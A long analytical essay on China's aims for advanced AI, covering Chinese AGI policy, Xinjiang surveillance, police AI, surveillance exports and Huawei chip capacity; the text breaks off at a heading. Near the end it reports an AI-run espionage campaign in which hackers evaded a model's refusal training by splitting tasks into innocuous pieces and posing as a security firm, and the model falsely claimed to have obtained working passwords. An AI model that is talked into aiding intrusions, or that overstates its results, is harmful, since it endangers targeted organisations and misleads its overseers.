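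Kang and colleagues argue that China's aims have not grown with its power, although many theorists of international politics expect a country's aims to do so. China's economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, but in their account its aims are the same as they were in the mid-twentieth century. This is the best available evidence that China's power does not by itself determine its aims.

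But throughout those years China faced a stronger United States with dozens of allies. Nobody has seen how the Party behaves without such a constraint, so its restraint so far is a poor guide to how it would act without one. The Qing dynasty's record is less reassuring. Kang and colleagues stress that Chinese claims to Tibet and Xinjiang go back to the Qing. But the Qing took control of both in the eighteenth century, when it was the strongest power in the region, so today's "enduring" claims include the results of an earlier expansion.

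Doshi's theory more directly predicts that a Chinese lead in decisive AI would produce Beijing's widest strategy yet. In his theory, Beijing widens its strategy whenever America looks weaker, and such a lead would make America look weaker than anything has since 1945. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *A Global Contest for Power and Influence* (2020) already described a Party that saw a rare historic chance to control a cluster of new technologies, including AI, and to leapfrog the United States, though in innovation rather than in power over other governments.

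Chinese scholars do not give a clear answer. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University wrote in 2021 that China's higher status gives it a new role that "cannot be reconciled" with American hegemony, according to a summary by MEMRI (2021), a Washington translation institute. Scobell and He quote Yan as saying that the PLA's mission will remain deterrence, not expansion. Yan could consistently hold both views, since a country can reject another's leadership without seeking global dominance.

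Scobell and He allow that Beijing's aims could grow, but only after an upheaval such as the absorption of Taiwan. Even then, they expect China to look first to the nearby seas and perhaps later to a sphere of influence in the western Pacific. They were not writing about decisive AI, which would be a larger upheaval than absorbing Taiwan and would not be confined to one region.

A lead in AI would also test the survival motive in a way that economic growth does not, because it might last only a year or two. Chinese leaders who believed that Washington meant to destroy them would then have one chance to remove the threat for good, and a frightened leader might take it as readily as an ambitious one. They might begin by demanding that American troops leave Japan and end by demanding control over American data centres. However, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from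 1945 to 1949, and it did not use its monopoly to dictate Soviet policy, even though it feared the Soviet Union. The comparison is loose, because the United States had few bombs and a public tired of war, but it shows that a government can hold a frightening advantage without using it fully.

The argument about AI therefore requires only that the Party would impose its will on other powers if it could do so safely, not that it has a plan for 2049, as Doshi tries to prove. Kang and colleagues have the better evidence about what the Party wants now, at least outside Asia. But both their evidence and Doshi's are a much weaker guide to what it would do with decisive AI.

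### What would change the odds?

Minran Liu, an Australian scholar, asks in *We want to know what China wants* (Pearls and Irritations) whether any evidence would make people who fear Chinese domination reconsider, and what it would be. If none would, he says, they have stopped investigating. It is fair to ask their opponents the same question, and some possible answers are reasonably concrete.

China's treatment of settled borders is one way to test the claim that its aims are fixed. Russia took about a million square kilometres from China in the nineteenth century, and Beijing does not ask for it back. If a much stronger China reopened that question, or its treaties with Vietnam, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The claim would become more credible if China kept to those treaties while its neighbours grew weaker.

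The subjects of Beijing's demands are also evidence of its aims. So far it has mostly used pressure over Taiwan, Tibet, criticism of the Party, disputed waters and trade. A regime focused on survival would keep pressing on those subjects, perhaps harder. Telling Brazil whom to elect, or Germany how to run its army, would be hard to explain as self-protection. Internal Party documents would also help answer the question, particularly if those from after 2017 set out global goals that Xi leaves out of his public speeches.

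One test of Doshi's theory is already under way. The United States has been cutting its funding for international bodies and quarrelling with its allies, and if he is right, Beijing will treat this as an opening. Kuo quotes Da Wei of Tsinghua University, who does not think China has the capability to fill the gap or much appetite for doing so. When Paul wrote in 2021, China had one treaty ally, North Korea, and one official overseas base, in Djibouti. If it starts promising to defend distant governments and stationing troops on their soil, that will show Doshi was right about its ambitions beyond Asia as well as within it.

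## Is Beijing trying to build AI powerful enough to dominate others?

The Chinese government's intentions for AI are mostly public, because leaders use published plans and meeting summaries to tell officials, banks and companies what to work on. These documents are better evidence of priorities than Xi's assurances to foreigners, since officials are unlikely to fund a goal that nobody has told them about. But a secret order to a laboratory or the PLA would not appear in them.

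### What the leadership has told its officials

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) called for Chinese AI to keep up with the world's best by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and lead generally by 2030, when the core industry should be worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). The State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage" and hoped that AI would help with economic growth, national defence and social stability. The plan does include something like AGI, as one research goal is to combine human and machine thinking in systems that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But this is one entry in a very long list that also includes quantum computing and polar robots.

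The Politburo first promoted "general artificial intelligence" in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, according to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. Two years later it devoted a whole study session to AI. At these sessions, held about every six weeks, Politburo members hear a lecture on one subject, usually from an outside expert, followed by a speech from Xi. According to ChinaTalk, preparation can take months and include three rehearsals, so the sessions usually publicize views Xi already holds.

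Xi told a Politburo study session that to "win superiority in the field of AI" China needed breakthroughs in basic theory and had to master high-end chips and basic software. He also wanted the work to be "strongly oriented toward applications". Outsiders see only the state news agency's summary of the session, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

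The summary does not mention AGI. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of expert comments, Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out that the summary also leaves out language models and AI agents, and that the lecturer was a specialist in computer vision. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Beijing expected to win by getting AI widely used, while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society took Xi to mean "game on for AI supremacy". The word "superiority" in the summary is vague enough to allow these opposite readings.

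The government was more specific in August 2025, when it set out its "AI Plus" initiative in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It wants AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Most of the document covers where to use AI, including laboratories, factories, schools and government offices. In a short passage on models, the government calls for research along several technical paths but sets no target for how capable the models should be. China could meet the adoption targets with models a year behind the American ones.

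### Half a sentence on AGI

In March 2026, AGI appeared in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, at least in some translations. The plan sets national policy for 2026 to 2030, and such plans influence budgets and officials' careers. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one.

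One of those mentions ends a sentence that encourages innovation in AI agents, robots and other fields. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* translates it into English as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese original, quoted in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively".

The larger dispute is over how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Chinese speakers use the phrase for AGI, but *tongyong* also means "general-purpose", so it can describe any AI with many uses. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, calls its appearance in the plan the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, prefers "general-purpose AI", which drops the American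 idea of a human-like mind. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, accepts either translation in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) but warns that the Chinese term may not carry the same connotations as "AGI".

Chinese officials have used the phrase "general AI" in both senses, judging by examples in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Since 2020, Beijing's city government and the science ministry have backed a "general AI" research institute that aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is AGI by most definitions. In 2023, Anhui province co-hosted a "general AI" contest for applications, with subsidies for some winners who brought their projects there, which sounds more like ordinary industrial promotion.

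Even if the phrase does mean AGI, "exploring pathways" doesn't commit anyone to a date or a budget. Schaefer thinks the hedge suggests that Beijing is not convinced that scaling up today's models is the only route. The premier's work report for 2026, published alongside the plan, did not mention AGI. The plan promises feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, while American companies are putting hundreds of thousands of AI chips into single data centres. The plan reserves the phrase "extraordinary measures" for reducing China's dependence on foreign technology, above all chips. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

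But a government that says it is "exploring" something can also fund it. Beijing's city government used almost the same words in May 2023, in measures that also pooled computing power and funded research on large models. The half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan will matter if ministries follow it with similar programmes.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. In the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and described AI as moving from the digital world into the physical one, but did not mention AGI. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places and welcomed a new Chinese-led AI organisation based in Shanghai.

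He also put China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more, the 2017 plan's 2030 target for the core AI industry. If the two categories are comparable, China met that target four years early.

Xi's warning about "loss of control" was new. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it was his first known reference to that risk from AI in particular. It is unclear what he meant, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, links Beijing's new tone to the progress of Chinese models. She thinks that as they near the frontier, Beijing sees that it must address other countries' worries about safety for them to accept it as a leader in AI. She leaves open whether the change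 is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

If Xi does fear AI that escapes human control, he has reason to go slowly with the most powerful systems, but also to want the Party, not an American company, to supervise the first of them. Costigan doubts that such fear will stop Beijing. After the 2025 study session, she argued that officials would accept AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

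### Is China running a different race?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes the best-known case that Beijing is not racing to AGI. He told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to speed up industry, medicine, science and public services, and that AGI is not their goal. His essay *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes three contests that Chinese developers care about more: making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them, and putting AI into machines. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (September 2025) likewise contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

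Chan attributes the difference to Beijing's priorities and the companies' lack of chips and capital. Developers who focus on efficiency because the government favors it will probably continue to do so, but those who chose it because they couldn't get enough chips may switch as soon as they can.

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that Beijing wants both AGI and widespread everyday use of AI, and that people who contrast the two have misunderstood Chinese policy. In its account, each goal helps the other, because widespread use brings in revenue and public support, while frontier research gives China general AI that no foreigner can cut off. It traces this strategy from the 2017 plan through local programmes in Beijing, Anhui, Inner Mongolia and Shanghai to AI Plus.

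The point about both goals is sound, because a company that sells millions of AI agents has more money and more data for training the next model. The local programmes are also evidence, particularly Shanghai's April 2025 call for projects in five branches of "general AI", including robotics and brain-inspired systems.

But Jamestown finds AGI in the national texts by defining it very loosely. It treats the AI Plus targets for agents and smart devices as "applied AGI", and says that Xi's 2018 remarks on AI presupposed AGI ambitions, although he never used the term. By that standard, almost any government with an AI policy is pursuing AGI.

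The Jamestown side got some better evidence in the summer of 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 shocked people who thought Chinese laboratories had given up on the frontier. A later essay in The Wire China attributes that mistake to analysts who saw Beijing's interest in economic uses of AI and concluded that China was "not AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI is coming and matters enormously. The two models show that Chinese companies are competing at the frontier. They are weaker evidence of the government's aims, because it might have been content with less capable models.

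Official language also gives no reason to single China out. Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan calls for winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", while the American AI Action Plan seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". An analyst in Beijing who applied Jamestown's method to American documents would find much more to worry about than Jamestown found in Chinese ones.

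### What founders want and what the money buys

Some Chinese executives have far more ambitious goals for AI than those in their government's plans. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng has told DeepSeek's investors much the same about AGI. Jamestown quotes Wu as evidence of what the party-state believes, but he has an interest in attracting investors, and American executives talk this way too. His remark does show that the Party tolerates such ambition. Costigan thinks companies know that they may discuss AGI but that it must not become China's whole approach to AI.

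The spending figures fit Chan's account better than Jamestown's. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. China's new national venture capital fund, which has robots as one of its main targets, has $138 billion, equal to about 11 weeks of the four American companies' spending.

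The fund is only part of what the state provides. Chinese banks had lent 3.63 trillion yuan (about $500 billion) to small and medium-sized technology firms by the end of 2025, according to Triolo, and some now aim to increase their lending to innovative companies by around 30%. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly get discounts of up to half on their electricity. Nobody has a reliable total for state support of AI, but most of the visible money goes to chips, robots and ordinary technology companies. A government set on reaching AGI first would presumably give more of that money to the few laboratories that might build it.

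Beijing's crash programme is for chips. Chan calls the drive for a self-sufficient semiconductor industry "Manhattan Project-like", the same comparison that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission used when it proposed an American AGI programme. If China later decided to race for AGI, better chips would be its greatest need, so this spending keeps that option open whatever Beijing intends now.

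### Could China get there without a plan?

Private companies, rather than a government AGI programme, brought the United States to the AI frontier, and officials worked out afterwards what the models meant for national security. China could acquire powerful AI in the same way. The Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes in state-funded projects. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, points out that Beijing does not tell companies which models to build. It makes some choices cheaper through subsidies and purchasing rules, and companies adjust before anyone orders them to. If DeepSeek or Alibaba built an AGI, the Party could immediately demand the use of it.

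This makes Chan's argument less reassuring, because the Party's present goals are a poor guide to what it will own in five years if Liang and Wu are pursuing AGI anyway. But companies acting alone would probably do no more than keep China at or just behind the frontier. To acquire decisive AI, they would have to pull well ahead of American rivals that each spend about nine times as much as Alibaba. That would probably take either a large technical breakthrough or a government decision to concentrate the country's chips on one or two developers. Loke noted in 2025 that the government had chosen not to back "handpicked AGI champions" in this way.

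Beijing could change its mind. American restrictions on Huawei during Donald Trump's first term, and on AI chips from 2022, led it to make chip self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. Policy changed quickly, but production followed more slowly, and in 2025 Chinese companies still supplied only 41% of the country's AI chips.

The leadership has responded to AI itself at varying speeds. The Politburo's two study sessions on AI each came about two and a half years after the event that made the subject urgent. The first followed the victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the second followed the release of ChatGPT. But AI agents appeared in the Five-Year Plan only a few months after they became popular, which Schaefer found startlingly fast.

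The latest candidate for such a shock is Mythos, a model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 and that could break into test networks that earlier models could not. Three months later, in Shanghai, Xi talked about safety, open-source software and help for poorer countries, and did not announce a crash programme. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because an international conference would be an odd place to announce one.

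If Beijing decided to race, it could start without waiting for new factories. The Five-Year Plan calls for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, so that idle data centres can take on work from busy ones. This is meant to waste fewer chips, but the government could also use the system to locate chips and commandeer them. Training one model on different makes of chip in distant cities is difficult, and China's combined computing power would still be far smaller than America's. Even so, an order to take chips from Alibaba's shopping business and give them to DeepSeek would be much stronger evidence of a race than new wording in a plan.

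## What does surveillance at home show about Chinese aims abroad?

The Party's use of weaker AI systems on its own citizens is better evidence of how it would treat people at the mercy of a powerful one than Beijing's AI plans, which reveal little about this. That is why people who call China the foremost risk so often cite Xinjiang, where the police built the country's most intrusive surveillance programme. Outsiders know a good deal about how it worked.

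### How police in Xinjiang picked people out

From late 2016 the government detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a database supplied by a state-owned military contractor, flagged some of them to the police. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used with the database, and a Berlin security company took the code apart. Human Rights Watch published the results in 2019 in *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

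The IJOP drew on facial-recognition cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters, petrol stations and sensors that picked up the identifying codes of nearby phones. Officials also supplied information. From 2014, Xinjiang sent 200,000 of them to visit households and record details such as height, blood type and religious practice. The IJOP app also prompted them to log any use of 51 "suspicious" network tools, including WhatsApp, and to note whether a person belonged to one of 36 problematic types.

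The system then flagged anything out of the ordinary, mostly by simple rules. For example, if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, it sent an officer to find out why. It also raised alerts when someone used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad "too long" or had a phone that dropped off the network. The officer questioned the person, filled in a form and noted whether the police should investigate further. At a checkpoint, an alert could instruct officers to arrest the person immediately.

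A woman living abroad told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone when he travelled back to Xinjiang. He explained that phones in the country where he lived came with the app installed, and she sent a receipt for the phone as proof. Soon afterwards the authorities took him to a camp, although no Chinese law makes it a crime to use WhatsApp.

Beijing defends the campaign as counter-terrorism, and Xinjiang had suffered real attacks, including a market bombing in 2014. But most of the behaviour the IJOP flagged had no clear connection with terrorism. The system used little advanced AI. The Party ran it with if-then rules and a huge number of officials, so a shortage of frontier models would not have stopped the campaign.

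### What language models have added

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, is the best recent account of AI in Chinese policing. Its authors used procurement documents, police announcements and job advertisements. They found that many local police forces announced uses for DeepSeek's models in 2025, such as predicting risks and dispatching officers. A town in Shanghai had earlier ordered software to watch for gathering crowds and raise an alarm automatically.

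Prosecutors in Shanghai use a program called the 206 System, which rates how dangerous a suspect is to society. Two academics with inside access found that decisions on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Defence lawyers cannot examine the model. A newer system in the city recommends sentences, and a prosecutor who wants a more lenient sentence than it recommends must explain why in writing. Chinese courts acquitted just 418 people in 2024, so defendants had little protection even without these systems.

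Software now does much of the censoring in China, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell it to smaller companies that must police their own users. People still handle satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Party will tolerate. Ryan and colleagues looked at more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found employers asking for "political acumen". They also warn that officials and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do.

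Some of this would probably exist in any country with many cameras and a backlog of court cases. Brazilian courts, for instance, have more than 140 AI programs. The Chinese state's spending on AI models for minority languages is harder to explain innocently. Commercial models are poor at Uyghur and Tibetan because there is little money in either, so the state is paying for better ones. Its stated purpose is to monitor what people say in those languages. European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* reports that the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, held a study session on governing the internet in November 2025 and embraced AI as a tool for doing so.

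### Does it prevent protest?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues tried to measure whether police AI works. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a government database of nearly three million procurement contracts. They identified about 28,000 contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security bodies.

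They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But a booming city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, so the economists also used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. When they looked only at unrest that the weather helped to predict, they found a larger effect of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

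It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduces unrest, because the police buy most of it where they expect trouble. The economists compared how prefectures with different amounts of police AI responded to weather that favours protest. In their simplest estimate, a one-standard-deviation rise in how far the weather favoured protest raised unrest by

0.92 − 0.23*A*

standard deviations, where *A* is the amount of AI the local police had already bought, in standard deviations above the average. A prefecture with one standard deviation more AI than average therefore had about a quarter less of this weather-driven unrest. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras without AI had no such effect, and neither did AI bought for hospitals, schools and banks, which suggests that the result is not just a sign of richer or better-run cities.

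The evidence that AI reduces unrest is the weaker half of the study. The figure of 0.23 is barely statistically significant, even by a loose standard, though the result is stronger once the economists adjust for population. The protest count also relies on news reports, and a police force that buys more AI may be better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues say that AI is not yet the main reason for China's political stability. Still, Chinese police clearly buy AI in response to unrest, and the AI probably helps them control it.

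### Enforcers who might refuse

Anthropic argues that the need for people to carry out surveillance and repression has always limited authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The Party found other officers who would, and hundreds of people died, possibly more. If enough commanders had refused, the Party might have had to negotiate. Armed drones would carry out such an order if whoever controlled them was willing to give it.

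So far AI has made Chinese enforcers more productive and more obedient without replacing many of them. A government can use AI to stop its agents from showing mercy long before it can do without them. Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer people a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks. In Xinjiang the IJOP created so much work that one official described colleagues whose eyes were "tired and reddened". Its app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, at a time when the authorities were detaining officials they thought disloyal. The Shanghai prosecutors who must justify leniency face a milder version of this pressure.

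This mechanism could also matter abroad. Ruling a hostile foreign population has usually taken large numbers of soldiers and local collaborators, and the United States struggled to control Iraq with about 170,000 troops. If automation greatly reduced the number of people needed for an occupation, one of the main practical limits on conquest would weaken for every country, whatever its intentions.

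### From repression to aggression

The argument from Xinjiang to global dominance has four steps:

1. The Party uses AI to repress people at home.
2. It does so because neither law nor conscience restrains it when it feels threatened.
3. It would treat foreigners the same way if it had power over them.
4. It wants that power.

The evidence of repression at home is overwhelming. The claim that the state faces little legal restraint is also well supported, since much of the surveillance in Xinjiang appears to have broken China's own laws and nobody could make the police stop. But even if both are true, we can infer almost nothing from them about whether the Party wants power over foreigners, because being autocratic at home is different from being aggressive toward other countries.

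How a government treats its own citizens often doesn't predict how it behaves abroad. Enver Hoxha's Albania was among the most repressive states in Europe, but it built bunkers across the country and invaded nobody. Burma's generals spent decades fighting their own ethnic minorities and largely shut out the rest of the world. Turkmenistan has a dreadful human rights record and a policy of permanent neutrality. France was a democracy when its army tortured prisoners in Algeria in the 1950s, as was the United States when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

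A better argument from Xinjiang concerns what the Party would do if it gained power over foreigners for some other reason. Albania's restraint abroad offers little reassurance on this question, because Albania never had the chance to rule anyone else. The Soviet Union had that chance after the Red Army occupied Eastern Europe in 1945, and Stalin's advisers helped set up secret police forces there on the Soviet model. An observer of Stalin's repression at home could have predicted how he would run Poland much better than whether he would take it.

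Hong Kong is the nearest Chinese equivalent, though an imperfect one because it has been part of China since 1997. Beijing had promised the city a high degree of autonomy for 50 years. After the huge protests of 2019, it imposed a national security law, and within a few years most of the leading opposition politicians were in prison or exile. The Party did not use the camps and home visits there that it used in Xinjiang. How it treats people under its control seems to depend on how threatening it finds them.

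Foreigners could be safer than Uyghurs under a China with decisive AI, or less safe. Most Brazilians pose no threat to Party rule, so the Party would have little reason to care what they say in private. But the United States and Japan can now retaliate against China, whereas the Uyghurs had no army and no state that could do so on their behalf. With decisive AI, China might no longer need to fear that retaliation. China's current conduct abroad is more direct evidence of what the Party wants from other countries.

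### Exiles, propaganda and spying

Chinese repression abroad falls most heavily on people from China. The authorities in Xinjiang pressed Turkic Muslims living in other countries for their addresses, phone numbers and workplaces, and the IJOP, the region's police surveillance system, flagged people as suspicious for having relatives abroad. Aylin, who lives abroad, told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had detained her mother and brother for buying a SIM card and using it to call her. The authorities can apply this kind of pressure without any power over a foreign government, because the relatives are in China.

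AI may extend China's surveillance abroad. According to Ryan and colleagues, China is seeking to use its minority-language monitoring on the same ethnic groups in countries along the Belt and Road. Hong Kong's police have pursued exiles more openly. In 2023 they offered HK$1 million (about $128,000) for information leading to the arrest of each of eight activists overseas. These actions violate other countries' sovereignty and frighten people who thought they had escaped. But the targets are the ones a government worried about its own survival would choose.

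Covert propaganda has a wider range of targets. In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media. The operators claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services, though OpenAI could not confirm this. A second group had used ChatGPT to write comments attacking Cai Xia, an exiled former professor at the Party's top academy. It had also used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles criticising the United States, and Latin American news sites published some of them.

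The attacks on Cai fit a regime protecting itself, but the Spanish articles look more like ordinary rivalry with Washington. They are evidence that Beijing, or people working for it, would like America to have less influence in Peru and Mexico, but not that Beijing wants to govern either country. Other powers also try to weaken their rivals' influence abroad. In 2020 and 2021 the American military used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines.

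In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a spying campaign that attacked about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data, while people stepped in at only a few decision points. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

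Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the campaign, but it published few technical details that would let outsiders check. If Anthropic was right, the campaign is good evidence that China will automate hostile operations against foreigners as soon as it has the tools to do so. It is weak evidence of any aim beyond espionage, which the United States and most other large countries also carry out.

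The campaign also complicates the argument about enforcers who refuse. Anthropic had trained Claude to turn down such work, so the hackers broke the job into innocent-looking pieces and told Claude it was helping a legitimate security company test its defences. Developers can train a model to refuse, but users can sometimes get around that training by deceiving the model, and a government that trained its own model could leave it out.

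### Who wants Chinese surveillance AI?

Anthropic says China's exports of repressive technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. If Beijing were deliberately spreading its system of control, that would be evidence of ambitions well beyond its borders. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines who buys these products and when.

Researchers collected 1,636 international deals for facial-recognition AI between 2008 and 2021 from company announcements and news reports. Chinese companies were the sellers in 250 of the deals and American companies in 215. Chinese companies sold to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, and American companies sold to 57.

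About half of China's surveillance AI sales went to mature democracies. To test whether autocracies were still unusually likely to buy it, the economists compared these sales with China's exports of other advanced technology, such as robots and lasers. By that comparison, an autocracy or weak democracy was about 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy to buy surveillance AI from China. The economists did not find the same bias in any other advanced Chinese export, and they found almost none in American surveillance AI.

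An autocracy or weak democracy was about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when its unrest was one standard deviation higher. Unrest did not lead these countries to buy more American surveillance AI or more Chinese robots, and it did not lead mature democracies to buy more Chinese surveillance AI. The buyers seem to have wanted the technology for much the same reason as the Chinese police, which was to control unrest.

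It is less certain that Chinese surveillance AI damages democracy in the countries that buy it. Countries that bought more of it during unrest also saw their elections become less free and fair, but a ruler already dismantling democracy would probably both buy the technology and weaken elections. Elections also worsened in similar countries that bought from American companies during unrest, though that estimate is less precise. Of 21 undemocratic countries that bought a lot of Chinese AI in years of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that bought less. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

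Buyers' demand explains this pattern better than a plan in Beijing does. China does not control when protests break out in Africa or Central Asia, and countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy surveillance AI. American companies' ethical objections do not explain the pattern either. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced bans on such sales, the first in 2018, and Chinese exports were already skewed towards autocracies before then.

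Beijing helped create the industry, mainly by being its best customer. In their earlier study, Beraja and colleagues found that facial-recognition companies produced about 49% more software within two years of winning a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Because the Party feared its own people, Chinese companies developed a product that other governments with the same fear wanted. Those governments control the cameras they buy, unless the equipment gives Beijing hidden access.

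China's leaders may still welcome the result, since a friendly autocrat who survives a wave of protests is useful to them. They could also be encouraging sales through cheap loans, which Beraja and colleagues say their data cannot rule out. Contracts and loan terms would help settle whether this is deliberate policy. The case that it is would be much stronger if Chinese state banks lent more cheaply for facial recognition than for roads or power stations, and did so mostly when a friendly government was in trouble.

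## Does the shortage of chips rule China out as first to decisive AI?

A country would need enormous numbers of advanced chips to build AI far ahead of everyone else's, whereas police in Xinjiang needed few. About 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That sevenfold gap makes it unlikely that China will be the first to build decisive AI, but doesn't rule it out, because Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the chips would suggest, and a few events could quickly narrow the compute gap.

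### What the chips are for

Training is the most familiar use of chips. A developer with more compute can train a larger model on more data, which usually makes it more capable. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the compute used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A developer that kept the same chips for two years would fall far behind.

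Running each copy of a finished model also takes chips. If two countries have the same model and one has seven times as many chips, it can run about seven times as many copies for tasks such as writing software or looking for weaknesses in the other country's networks. China's version of Amodei's "country of geniuses" would therefore have far fewer copies of the model.

Developers also use chips for research. They test new ideas on small models before committing to a big training run, and many of the ideas fail. This use matters most for a runaway lead, because even a million artificial researchers would make little progress if they spent most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

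### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 chip output from how much memory the company could obtain, since every AI chip needs memory beside it and Huawei is short of the best kind.

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old Samsung stock and memory smuggled in 2025 |
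| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Fast memory from two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled fast memory |

This adds up to 1.5 million chips. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Either version of the 950 is about half as fast as an H100, and the 910C is about three-quarters as fast. The 950s are therefore equivalent to roughly 540,000 H100s and the 910Cs to about 330,000. Their sum, about 870,000, is close to Epoch AI's published total of 880,000.

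Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, each nearly as powerful as four H100s on average, for a total equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei will make a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as fast, so it will produce less than 4% as much compute. The most favourable end of Epoch AI's range puts Huawei at 6%. McGuire used different assumptions about Huawei's factories and also arrived at 4% or less for 2026.

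Arithmetic speed is a rough guide to what a chip can do. Huawei's best chip roughly equals the H100 in memory speed, which matters more when a model is writing out its answers. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips spend more time idle. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100. DeepSeek later tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

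China's AI hardware may have improved since then. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Huawei is also good at connecting large numbers of weak chips. One of its systems links 384 of them at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans to link 8,192. But data slows down as it crosses a system that large, and Huawei has not published measurements showing by how much.

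### Why Huawei can't just make more

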